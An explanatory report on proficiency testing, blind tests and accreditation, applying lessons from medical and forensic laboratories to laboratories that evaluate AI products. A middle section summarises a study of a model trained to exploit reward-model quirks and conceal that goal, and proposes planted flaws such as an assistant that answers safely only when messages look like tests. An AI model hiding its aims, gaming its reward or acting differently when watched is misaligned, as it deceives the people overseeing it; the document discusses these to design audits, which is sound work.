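With three laboratories, the maximum score is 1.15, so none of them could reach the warning limit of 2, however wrong its result. At least six laboratories are needed for any score to exceed 2, and eleven for any to reach 3. The International Network has ten members, too few for any of them to reach 3. Other statistical methods give extreme results less weight, which reduces this problem, but a small group does better to set the permitted deviation in advance, based on how large an error would change a government's decision.

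### Who decides what the right answer is

*Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of an assigned value for medical laboratories: a reference method, a panel of experts, the consensus of all participants, or the consensus of participants that use the same method. The polio organisers had a simpler source, their own knowledge of what they had put in the tubes.

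Consensus can work well in chemistry. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001), a review for the US Department of Justice, cites several studies in which the average of many laboratories' results came very close to the true value. Some laboratories read too high and others too low, and with enough of them the errors largely cancel. But if most laboratories share an error, one with a correct result may adjust its equipment to match the wrong average. Rej points out that comparing laboratories only with others that use the same method can also keep a poor method in use.

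Most errors that AI laboratories make when measuring what a model can do, such as setting too low a limit on the length of answers, lower its score. The average of several hurried tests will therefore be too low, and the laboratory that did the best work will appear to be wrong. The majority can also be wrong when laboratories search for faults. Suppose ten laboratories try to make the triage assistant reveal another patient's records, and only one succeeds. That laboratory is right that the assistant can leak records, even though the other nine found no leak, and it can prove this by repeating the leak in front of them.

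A high score can also be wrong, for instance if the laboratory's software counts bad answers as correct. The organiser should ask any laboratory with an unusually high result for its full transcripts and have another team check them. Even if the check finds no errors, a score that depends on skilled prompting, like the American one, would be the wrong assigned value for a product such as the triage assistant, whose users will not write careful prompts.

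According to the ISO standard, setting values independently of the participants' results generally has advantages. For AI, this favours test material in which the organiser has planted the faults and so knows what they are, just as CDC knew what was in each tube.

### How laboratories gamed the tests

Accreditation bodies expect laboratories to take proficiency tests where suitable ones exist, under a policy of their global association, ILAC (2024). A laboratory that scores badly can lose customers or its licence, which gives staff a motive to treat test samples better than patients' samples.

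In a survey that Cembrowski and Vanderlinde published in 1988, many laboratories said they gave test samples special treatment. Some analysed the sample several times or gave it to a chosen member of staff. Others ran it just after calibrating the machine, or waited until everything was working at its best. Peterson and Gaensslen mention a 1985 study that found evidence of collusion on test results among doctors' office laboratories in one small area.

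The US Congress tightened the rules in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Laboratories have to test the samples the same way they test patients' samples, with the same number of repeats, and the director and the analysts sign a statement that they did so. Laboratories may not send the samples to another laboratory, or discuss results with one before the deadline. A laboratory that intentionally sends its samples to another can lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owner and operator can then lose the right to own or run any laboratory for two years.

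Some laboratories broke this last rule without intending to cheat. Many hospitals automatically send a patient's sample elsewhere if the first result is unusual, and staff sometimes did the same with a test sample. Revocation was originally mandatory, but in 2012 Congress gave regulators discretion, and in 2014 they introduced lighter penalties for less serious cases. A network that encourages referral should expect the same confusion and print on every test package whether participants may ask another laboratory for help.

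Theranos, a Californian company that said it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, showed another way to defeat the purpose of a proficiency test. It used both its own device, the Edison, and conventional machines from other manufacturers. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had split some proficiency samples in 2014, run them on both, and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. Managers then told staff to stop running the samples on the Edison and to report only the results from the conventional machines. An employee described the practice, without naming the company, to a New York State official, who replied that it would be a form of cheating. Theranos denied breaking the rules.

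Federal inspectors visited the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that autumn. Their letter of January 2016 listed five serious failings, concerning blood-cell testing, the control of test methods, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff. Proficiency testing was not among them, but the inspectors found that the Edison had often failed the company's own quality checks. If the Journal's account is right, good proficiency scores could not have revealed those failures, because the scores came from different machines.

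An AI laboratory could take more care over a proficiency test than over its ordinary work without any intent to deceive. Its best engineers might spend a week on the test with expensive scoring software, while a trainee handles the island's triage assistant with a cheaper set-up. The organiser should require the laboratory to use the same staff, software and number of repeats as it does for ordinary cases. If the test runs on the organiser's own computers, the organiser can check the number of repeats by counting the questions. It should ask for an explanation if a laboratory that normally asks 2,000 questions asks 40,000 in the test.

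### When laboratories don't know they are being tested

Blind tests, in which the samples are disguised as ordinary ones, measure routine work more reliably. LaMotte and colleagues compared blind and open testing in a 1977 study, summarised by Peterson and Gaensslen. In two trials, in 1973 and 1975, laboratories that tested urine for drugs received one set of samples openly and an identical set from hospital administrators or doctors, disguised as samples from patients. In every comparison, the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the open samples than in the disguised ones.

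*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reports how 13 drug-testing laboratories performed on blind samples during most of the 1970s and into 1981. Depending on the laboratory, they missed methadone in 0% to 33% of the samples that contained it, and barbiturates in 11% to 94%. Some also reported drugs that were not there. Performance did not improve significantly over the years. In contrast, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests by the two main American testing bodies usually showed accuracy of 90% to 95%.

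Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, concluded that laboratories that scored well on a mailed test did not necessarily do good work on patients' samples. In their study, scores on blind tests were 27 percentage points below the laboratories' averages on mailed tests.

Later studies found much smaller gaps:

| Laboratories | Correct on announced tests | Correct on blind tests |
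|---|---|---|
| US urine drug testing, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36–60% |
| US urine drug testing, 1987 (announced) and 1989 (blind) | 99.2% | 97% |
| US Army HIV testing, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |

Better technology and stricter standards probably explain much of the improvement. The early studies may also have been unfair to the laboratories. *Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine*, the 1987 study in the table, suggests that organisers of earlier studies had used samples containing less of a drug than the laboratories' methods were designed to detect. A customer who doesn't specify a sensitive test may get a cheap one that misses small amounts, even if the laboratory is careful. A ministry should therefore state how rare a fault the laboratory must be able to find, for example a data leak that happens once in 300 attempts.

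A few laboratories can still perform badly even when the average score is high. In 1996 Reilly and colleagues sent 22 laboratories blood from cows and goats that had eaten lead salts. Some samples were openly identified as tests, and others were disguised. Most laboratories did about as well on both, but six scored above 80% on the open samples and below 80% on the disguised ones.

The largest of the HIV studies found hardly any difference between blind and open testing. Schalla and colleagues, also in 1996, split almost 7,000 samples so that each laboratory received the same blood once as a patient's sample (blind) and once as a declared test (open). Of the 25 errors they counted, 14 were on the blind sample only, nine on the open one only and two on both, and the gap between 14 and nine could easily be chance.

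Surprise inspections are a cheaper compromise. New York State mailed laboratories blood samples to test for acidity and dissolved gases, and inspectors brought others on unannounced visits. Rej reports that laboratories averaged 91.6% on the mailed samples and 87.6% during visits. Staff knew both times that they were being tested, but during a visit they had no time to replace an electrode before running the samples.

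Blind tests are expensive because someone has to invent a believable patient or crime. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind DNA test would cost between 7 and 50 times as much as a declared one. In the first phase of their trial, they sent ten invented cases to DNA laboratories. One laboratory recognised the case as a test, and two cases were never finished, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police agency.

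The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, has since shown that a large laboratory can run blind tests regularly. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, it does so in six fields, including fingerprints and firearms, without a substantial increase in its budget. Police requests reach the analysts through case managers, who can slip an invented case in among the real ones. Smaller laboratories without a quality department would find this harder.

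A shared AI laboratory could copy Houston's method if it had an intake desk. A member ministry would submit an invented triage product with a known fault, and only the head of the desk would know that it was a test. The testers might become suspicious if they searched for the company and found nothing, so the organiser would need a plausible website and a contact person to answer questions. A small network could probably run only two or three such cases a year, alongside a larger announced test.

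### Anthropic's auditing experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes the experiment closest to a planted-flaw test for AI. The researchers trained a model to pursue a goal its users would not want, then asked other teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The goal was to get high scores from the automated systems that developers use to rate a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks of these systems, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general goal. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

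Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what its hidden goal was or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data for suspicious documents, questioned the model, and used software that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send questions through a developer interface and did not find the goal.

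This fits the view that deeper access helps, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. All the teams also examined the same altered model, with no unaltered one for comparison, so the experiment could not measure how often a team would report a hidden goal that did not exist.

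### A planted-flaw test for AI laboratories

An organiser could combine this idea with the polio panel. The organiser would take a model whose weights anyone can download and use it to build ten triage assistants that look the same to a user, named Unknown A to Unknown J. Six would have one planted flaw each, and four would have none. The organiser would give each laboratory one of several versions of the set and two weeks to report.

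The flaws should be of different kinds, because laboratories can be good at finding one kind and bad at another:

| Planted flaw | How the organiser creates it | What a correct report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misses heart attacks that cause nausea and back pain | Trains the model on wrong answers | The symptoms that produce the bad advice |
| Shows a user another patient's details | Changes the software around the model | A repeatable leak, using invented patients |
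| Gives safe advice only when a message looks like a test | Trains it to answer tidy and untidy messages differently | A comparison of the two kinds of message |
| Sends patients to a clinic that has closed | Leaves an outdated document among its sources | The wrong advice and the document behind it |

Before the test begins, a second institute that knows the planted flaws should confirm that each one appears reliably and that the four sound assistants have none of them. This check matters because training a model to give one kind of wrong answer can also change its other answers. A laboratory may therefore find a real fault that nobody planted. If its transcripts support the finding, the organiser should give it credit and correct the answer key.

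The organiser would score each laboratory by counting the planted flaws it found and the false alarms it raised. Z scores don't suit this test because the results aren't measurements. The test needs the four assistants without planted flaws because otherwise a laboratory could pass by reporting a vague problem with every product. A reasonable initial pass mark might be at least five of the six flaws found and no more than one false alarm.

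Six flaws are too few for much certainty. A laboratory that finds all of them might still find only 61% of such flaws in general (the 95% lower limit, 0.05^(1/6)). If it finds all 18 over three years, the limit rises to 85%. The organiser should therefore publish results over several years and say when key staff have left, because a former team's record is weak evidence of how well its successors will perform.

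The organiser could also run the test at two levels of access, once through a developer interface and once with the model's weights. If laboratories find most of the flaws through the interface, small governments can ask developers for only that and keep their bargaining power for other requests. If laboratories need the weights, as the Anthropic experiment gives some reason to expect, the ministry should be more cautious about a clean report on a product whose developer refused to share them.

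A pass does not make the next product safe. Suppose 20% of the triage products that come to the laboratory have a serious flaw, and that the laboratory finds 80% of these flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound products. After a report that found nothing, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)

or about 5%. That is a large improvement on 20%, but one in twenty of the products that the laboratory clears would still be dangerous.

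Even this estimate depends on real flaws being as easy to find as planted ones. The organiser plants flaws that someone has already thought of, each with a trigger or cause it can describe. A real product may give slightly worse advice to older patients across hundreds of symptoms, with no single trigger. To make the test more realistic, the organiser could collect faults that hospitals reported after launch and rebuild them in its test assistants.

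The test also covers only the languages in which the organiser has planted flaws. A laboratory that finds all six in English could miss one that appears only when a patient uses the island's everyday word for chest pain. The ministry's nurses could help the organiser plant such a flaw by writing fifty messages with the word and fifty without it. The organiser would then train one of the assistants to respond badly to the messages that contain it.

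## Who certifies the laboratory

A laboratory that finds five of six planted flaws has shown that its staff could find them during those two weeks. The island's ministry also needs to know whether the laboratory keeps its raw data and whether anyone checks the trainees' work. The ministry's two employees cannot inspect a laboratory on another continent, so they would have to rely on accreditation, and they would need some reason to trust the accreditor.

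### From a fish sample to a global agreement

Suppose a laboratory in Namibia measures mercury in fish bound for Spain. It applies to an accreditation body under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and lists the exact tests it wants on its certificate. Assessors read its procedures and then visit. They watch an analyst prepare and measure a sample, then pick an old report and trace its figures back to the instrument's raw data. The laboratory must correct anything that falls short of the standard. People who took no part in the visit then decide whether to grant accreditation. Assessors return at least every two years, and the whole cycle repeats at least every five years.

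Medical laboratories use a different standard, ISO 15189, which also covers how staff prepare patients, label samples and help doctors interpret results. A standard for testing the triage assistant would need to be as broad, because badly written test cases would mislead the ministry even if the laboratory ran the test perfectly.

Accreditation bodies have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011. Experts from other accreditation bodies check compliance by visiting the body's office and watching its assessors work in a laboratory. A body that passes this peer evaluation can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's certificates as equivalent to their own. The Spanish buyer can then accept the Namibian mercury result without paying for a second test. Governments can still insist on their own tests, because an arrangement between accreditation bodies cannot limit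 a ministry's powers.

Until the end of 2025, accreditation bodies had two worldwide associations: ILAC for laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over the work of both on 1 January 2026 and launched its own recognition arrangement. Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, traces the merger to a decision of October 2019 and counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members. ENAC dates the legal founding to October 2024, while *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Officially Launched* (2026), from Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, dates the registration in New Zealand to December 2024. Laboratories noticed little change, and Singapore's accreditation council, SAC, assured its customers that existing accreditations and the old ILAC and IAF marks would stay valid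 during the transition.

No higher body inspects the global organisation. Its members evaluate each other, so they can all lack expertise in the same area, and AI could easily become such an area. The arrangement covers all testing under ISO/IEC 17025. A certificate for an AI test could therefore be accepted abroad immediately, even if none of the peers who evaluated the accreditation body had ever seen an AI system tested.

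### One accreditation body for fourteen countries

Most small economies have too few laboratories to support a national accreditation body. Of the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), only South Africa and Mauritius have one. The other 14 share the SADC Accreditation Service (SADCAS) in Gaborone.

SADCAS registered in Botswana as a non-profit company in 2005, and the region's ministers approved it as a SADC institution in August 2007, according to its *Our Story*. According to its *2024/25 Annual Report*, it gained international recognition for testing and calibration laboratories in November 2015 and for medical laboratories and inspection bodies in October 2017, ten and twelve years after registration.

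In the meantime, Norway paid for much of SADCAS's start-up, and South Africa's accreditation body, which was already recognized, worked with SADCAS under a twinning agreement. Germany's national measurement institute is a partner today.

Each country has a national focal point, usually one or two officials in the trade ministry or standards bureau. They promote accreditation and put local laboratories in touch with SADCAS in Gaborone, but they don't assess them. Registered assessors do that, and a separate committee approves the accreditations. SADCAS can process applications in English, French and Portuguese. It carried out 335 assessments in the year to March 2025, a third of them remotely. Of the 335, 241 were periodic checks on laboratories and other bodies it had already accredited, and only 45 were of new applicants.

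SADCAS had 23 staff and had issued 349 certificates by the end of that year. (Its report gives the number of accredited facilities as 336 in one place and 346 in another.) About half of its accreditations are for medical laboratories, partly because health ministries and their funding partners supported applications from Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Malawi. Total income rose by a fifth to 42.5 million pula, a little over US$3 million. Governments and other donors gave 6.2 million pula, or 15% of the total, compared with 39% in one year of the previous decade. The surplus was less than 1% of income, and accreditation income was 17% below target.

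SADCAS's accreditation income gives a rough idea of what an accreditation body for AI laboratories could earn. That income was 32.7 million pula, or about 97,000 pula (some US$7,000) per facility. At that rate, five AI laboratories would bring in about $35,000 a year, hardly enough to pay one specialist assessor. A new body would also have to wait years for recognition. An AI laboratory shared by small states should therefore apply to an existing accreditation body, which should borrow assessors with AI expertise from abroad.

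### Why EU accreditation bodies may not compete

EU Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body. But a state that finds it makes no economic sense to run one, or to offer a particular service, should as far as possible use another member state's body. Malta could accredit its own food laboratories, for example, and use a larger country's body for AI laboratories.

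The regulation also forbids national accreditation bodies from operating for profit and from competing with each other or with the laboratories they assess. A laboratory must normally apply to the accreditation body in its own country. It can apply in another country only if its own has no accreditation body, or if that body does not offer the accreditation it needs or has not passed peer evaluation for it.

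Competition among accreditation bodies would lower prices, but it would also let a weak laboratory choose the most lenient assessor. Assessors would know that they could lose a customer over a strict finding, and the people who rely on the results would never learn that the laboratory had tried a stricter body first. Outside the EU, accreditation bodies often work in each other's countries. Small states that set up a shared AI laboratory should name its accreditation body in the founding agreement, so that the director cannot switch after a bad report.

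### Edited controls at Maryland General Hospital

In April 2003, 13 inspectors from the College of American Pathologists, a professional body that accredits medical laboratories, visited the laboratory of Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore. Westgard's *Maryland General*, citing testimony to Congress, reports that they found nine deficiencies, but the College still accredited the laboratory "with distinction". The laboratory had not carried out its own quality plan, for instance, and its medical director was not monitoring quality control.

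At the time, patients were getting unreliable HIV and hepatitis C results. A medical laboratory regularly tests samples with known contents, called controls, and should hold back patients' results if the controls come out wrong. *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember* (Paxton, 2005) reports that someone edited the control results to fall within the acceptable range, and that the laboratory ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted its own. Staff had complained repeatedly about faulty equipment. State inspectors uncovered the practice in January 2004 after a complaint, apparently from a former employee, according to CBS News. About 460 patients had received results that might have been wrong.

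The College's inspectors had examined the right part of the laboratory and found it badly managed, but they did not discover that the control results were false. A laboratory that knows when inspectors are coming can put its paperwork in order first, and after the scandal the College switched to unannounced inspections.

Congress held hearings and asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the whole system. GAO (2006) found too little data to say how common serious quality problems were in the roughly 36,000 American laboratories due for inspection every two years.

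An AI laboratory could do the same thing by changing scores after a test on a system with known faults. Assessors would be more likely to catch it, though, because transcripts can be stored for years, whereas a blood sample is usually gone by the time they arrive. Suppose a laboratory has issued 200 reports and altered the scores in ten. An assessor who recalculates the scores in five randomly chosen reports from the original transcripts has a 23% chance of finding at least one altered report. With 30 reports the chance is 81%, and software can do most of the recalculation overnight. The transcripts must be stored where the laboratory's staff cannot edit them.

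### The accreditation that Immensa did not have

In September and October 2021, people in south-west England noticed that their rapid home tests for COVID-19 were positive but the laboratory tests that followed were negative. Many of the samples had gone to a private laboratory in Wolverhampton that the company Immensa ran under a government contract.

After an investigation, the UK Health Security Agency reported in November 2022 that Immensa's staff had set the wrong threshold for separating positive from negative results. The agency estimated that about 39,000 infected people had received a negative result. Many went back to work or school, and the error may have led to some 55,000 further infections and just over 20 deaths.

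When the error became public, officials said that the national accreditation body, UKAS, had accredited the laboratory. UKAS replied that it had accredited neither Immensa nor its sister company, Dante Labs. No accreditation assessor had cleared the laboratory, so none had overlooked the wrong threshold. The UK Health Security Agency concluded that no single step by the government's testing programme would have prevented the mistake, but it recommended changes to help officials detect such problems faster.

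Accreditation might not have prevented the error either, because an assessor who came in June could not have seen a threshold that staff got wrong in September. Routinely comparing results between laboratories was more promising. If one laboratory reports far fewer positives than others that receive samples from the same towns, somebody should call it that day. A network of AI laboratories could compare failure rates in the same way, at least for products that several of them test.

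The false claim of accreditation was the easiest part to check. Accreditation bodies publish online directories with each laboratory's certificate and list of tests. Looking up a laboratory there takes five minutes, and the ministry should do it before signing a contract.

### What the auditors of PIP did not open

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women or more worldwide. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

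The implants had carried the European CE mark throughout. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government designates to check products. PIP had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the file on the implant's design and repeatedly audited the factory's quality system. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came and showed them false records.

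TÜV did not test the implants or compare PIP's purchases with its production. That comparison would have shown that the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to act on any evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

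By then, the European Commission had changed its advice. In 2013 it recommended unannounced audits and told notified bodies to check that purchases of key materials matched the number of finished products. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

An assessor could use the purchasing check on an AI laboratory. If the laboratory reports putting 50,000 questions to a commercial model, it should have a bill for them, and the company that runs the model should have a record of how much text the model processed. The laboratory would have to forge both to hide that it had invented half its results.

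PIP's case differs from the other two because TÜV was certifying a manufacturer, not a laboratory, and the manufacturer was committing fraud. But both TÜV and the inspectors in Baltimore mainly checked whether an organisation had a proper system on paper. Auditors could easily make the same mistake with the most widely used AI standard.

### Management standards and AI laboratories

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company can get a certificate by showing, for instance, that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns people to deal with them and learns from incidents. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the companies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. Accreditation bodies already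 accredit these certifiers.

If the developer of the triage assistant has a 42001 certificate, the ministry knows that somebody there is responsible for medical risks and follows a procedure. The certificate doesn't show how many heart attacks the assistant misses, because the standard sets no pass mark for that and an auditor can do the job properly without testing the assistant at all.

A certificate for a laboratory that tests AI would have to come under ISO/IEC 17025 or something similar. None of the three countries with the most obvious candidates appears to have a scheme designed for such laboratories:

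- Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, matches companies that use AI with specialist testing firms, but taking part does not make a firm accredited.
- In the United Kingdom, a government roadmap of September 2025 favoured beginning with professional certification for the individuals who assess AI, because the standards for accrediting whole firms were not ready.
- In the United States, a programme at NIST accredits laboratories that test encryption products and voting machines, but has no equivalent for AI models.

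The American encryption scheme is the most useful precedent of the three. Laboratories feed standard inputs into a product and compare its outputs with published correct answers. This works because the mathematics allows only one correct output for each input, whereas few questions about a triage assistant have a single right answer.

### Three American state laws

Accreditation bodies have been slow to take up AI, but American states have started to regulate its evaluators directly. Kalkar and colleagues list several laws and bills from 2025 and 2026. California, Connecticut and Illinois have passed laws on who may evaluate AI or how, and two of the laws use the term "independent verification organization" for a state-approved outside evaluator. Virginia has commissioned a study, Ohio has a bill for a voluntary licence, and two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license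 evaluators of the most powerful models.

| | California | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2026 | 9 September | 2 June | 6 July |
| Who approves the evaluator | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection (at most five evaluators) | Nobody, the developer picks one |
| Timetable | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Yearly audits from 2028 |
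| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, the largest ones |
| What the evaluator examines | Risks of an AI system or model | Whether a model keeps risks to agreed levels | Whether a developer complies with the law's safety rules |

The California law is modest. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state agency to write criteria for designating evaluators, covering technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Under the statute, 2028 is the agency's deadline for having the rules ready, though Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation.

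No developer has to hire a designated evaluator. An earlier version of the bill offered a strong incentive to do so. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped this presumption, and an audit is now only relevant evidence. Developers have lost much of the reason to volunteer, but an evaluator's mistake will not automatically shield them. A companion law, AB 1405, adds a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*).

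Connecticut's law is more detailed about the evaluator's methods. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires an applicant to define an acceptable level for each risk it wants to verify, propose a measurable indicator and a target, and explain where the target comes from. The applicant drafts these standards, which Kalkar and colleagues call "state-set", and the state accepts or rejects the application. Two evaluators could therefore verify the same kind of medical chatbot against different limits, and a developer could choose the evaluator with the easier limits. Partly to prevent this, EU law forbids accreditation bodies from competing with each other.

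The act has some good safeguards. Evaluators must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The commissioner can remove an evaluator if a verified model causes the harm it was supposed to prevent because of the evaluator's methods. Developers can use a verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or damage, but not against the state, and only for the risks it covered. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins, and recommend how Connecticut and other states could recognise each other's evaluators where that would be useful. By then, perhaps no approved evaluator will have much of a record.

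Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, while the comparable laws of California and New York do not. The requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using computing power above a very high threshold. The auditor must be competent and have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

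The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules, such as writing and following a safety framework and publishing the required reports. This is more like auditing a management system than running a laboratory test. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer complied fully even if its model gives bad medical advice in 50 languages, because the law deals with catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

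Small governments abroad will still benefit from the audits, because the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each one within 30 days. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The ministry could read the published copy for free and see how the developer of the triage assistant's underlying model runs its internal controls.

None of the three laws requires an evaluator to pass the chain of checks that the Namibian fish laboratory has to pass. A state agency that designates an evaluator does not have to watch it run a test or recalculate an old report, and no peers from other states check the agency.

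### Should accreditation wait for better methods?

Malackowski and Malackowski argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the auditor register on similar grounds. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that the register was premature without objective standards for judging auditors and would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but its objection still deserves an answer.

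Accreditation confirms that a laboratory can carry out a method competently, but it adds little if the method measures the wrong thing. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it developed itself, as long as it validates the method by showing that it is fit for its purpose. A chemist can validate a test for mercury by adding a known amount to clean fish and checking whether the test finds it. It is much harder to show that a low score on a test for deception means a model will not deceive anyone after launch. Accreditation for such a test could do more harm than no accreditation, because an otherwise cautious ministry might stop asking questions.

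Assessors are also in short supply. Kalkar and colleagues report that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Many of them know each other and think alike about which risks matter. An accreditation body would have to recruit its AI assessors from this same group, so two evaluators might inspect each other's laboratories within the same year.

Early accreditation could also discourage laboratories from updating their methods. If a certificate names a particular set of questions, the laboratory has a reason to keep using them after they leak. Accreditation bodies have a partial remedy called a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update a method within agreed limits and validate the change itself. Assessors then check at their next visit how the laboratory made and validated the change. Under such a scope, an AI laboratory could replace test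 cases that are no longer useful, but it would need a new assessment to move from testing medical advice to testing hacking.

The case for starting now is that certificates already apply to single tests, so nobody has to decide whether "AI evaluation" as a whole is ready. Some tests have a known answer to check against and others don't:

| Test | What the assessors could check it against | Ready for accreditation? |
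|---|---|---|
| Scoring stored triage conversations in a named language | Scores agreed by clinicians who speak it | Yes, once the clinicians have scored a set |
| Extracting patient records from a test copy of a product | Invented records planted beforehand | Yes |
| Measuring how often a named version misses emergencies in a fixed set of cases | An assistant with planted faults | Yes, for those cases only |
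| Judging whether a model could help attackers break into real networks | Practice targets, which are easier or simply different | Not yet |
| Finding out whether a model hides harmful aims | A few models that researchers trained to hide one | No |

The second approach is better for a small government. The ministry's most urgent questions are in the upper half of the table, and if it waited for a validated test of hidden aims, it would have no outside check on the laboratory that measures missed heart attacks. An assessment would also catch faults unrelated to unsettled science, such as lost transcripts or software that cuts answers short.

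One weakness of narrow certificates is that people do not read them. British officials misstated whether a laboratory had any accreditation, and a busy minister who hears that the shared laboratory is "accredited for AI testing" will probably not ask which tests that covers. The laboratory should state on the first page of every report which results come from accredited tests and which do not. For example, a report on the triage assistant might mark the data-leak test as accredited and the section on cyberattacks as exploratory.

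Until an accreditation body has suitable assessors, a network could run its own scheme, as WHO does for polio laboratories. WHO reviews each laboratory every year on its proficiency score, speed, workload and inspection results. A polio laboratory that falls short can keep working while another laboratory confirms its results. An AI network could begin by using the same scheme for two or three tests. It should invite an inspector from an established accreditation body from the first year, because otherwise the network's own members would be judging a laboratory they pay for and depend on.

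## Who pays, and what happens when a funder leaves

A shared laboratory has to pay its staff even in months when no member sends it a case, so its members must agree on how to split the cost. WHO's measles and rubella laboratory network did not need such an agreement for about 25 years because the United States paid, but those payments stopped in 2025.

### How the measles network lost its grant

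Doctors can easily confuse measles with other illnesses that cause a fever and a rash, so they need a laboratory to confirm it. More than 760 laboratories in the network tested over 500,000 samples in 2024, 27% more than the year before, according to PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge*. The American grant was about $8 million a year, according to Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025). That is only about $16 a sample, though the full cost was higher because some laboratories in rich countries supplied their own buildings and staff.

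On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The order also ended the network's funding, according to CSIS's *A Quarter-Century of Disease Prevention Efforts at Risk*. The money was a voluntary grant from CDC, separate from membership dues, so it was not protected by the American law that requires a year's notice before the country leaves WHO. CDC said it would keep paying for measles laboratories in the United States but not abroad.

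The United States had selfish reasons to continue. At the time, American measles outbreaks began with infections from other countries. CSIS cites an estimate that the public health response to an outbreak in Washington State in 2018 and 2019 cost nearly $50,000 per case. At that price, $8 million would pay for the response to about 160 cases. An outbreak that began in Texas had passed 400 cases by the spring of 2025.

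If the 190 or so countries in the network had split the cost equally, replacing the grant would have cost each of them only about $42,000 a year. But a country benefits when laboratories elsewhere find measles, whether or not it has paid. A Turkish professor told NPR that the network helped Turkey follow measles in Syria and Iraq. Each government could therefore hope that another would pay.

On 29 May the WHO Foundation (2025), which raises private money for WHO, appealed for $3.6 million to support 20 priority laboratories and the measles response in 22 high-risk African countries. It warned that laboratories could begin to close that year. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation offered to match donations up to $2 million. The appeal raised $2 million in 2025, half of it from ELMA, according to WHO Foundation's *We support the Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network*. The total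 was 56% of the target and a quarter of the lost annual grant. Other donors evidently gave only about half of what was needed to receive ELMA's full match.

The Foundation also gives a much larger budget of $22 million a year, which in the appeal covers both the laboratories and WHO's wider measles and rubella programme. Swissinfo's *WHO’s global lab network faces collapse without new funding* reports that the United States had paid another $5 million a year for WHO specialists who respond to outbreaks and organise vaccination campaigns. This brings the American contribution to $13 million. The other $9 million may include costs that the United States never covered, or WHO's plan to extend the network to more diseases. The Foundation's later page describes the $22 million as the budget for the network alone, which is probably shorthand.

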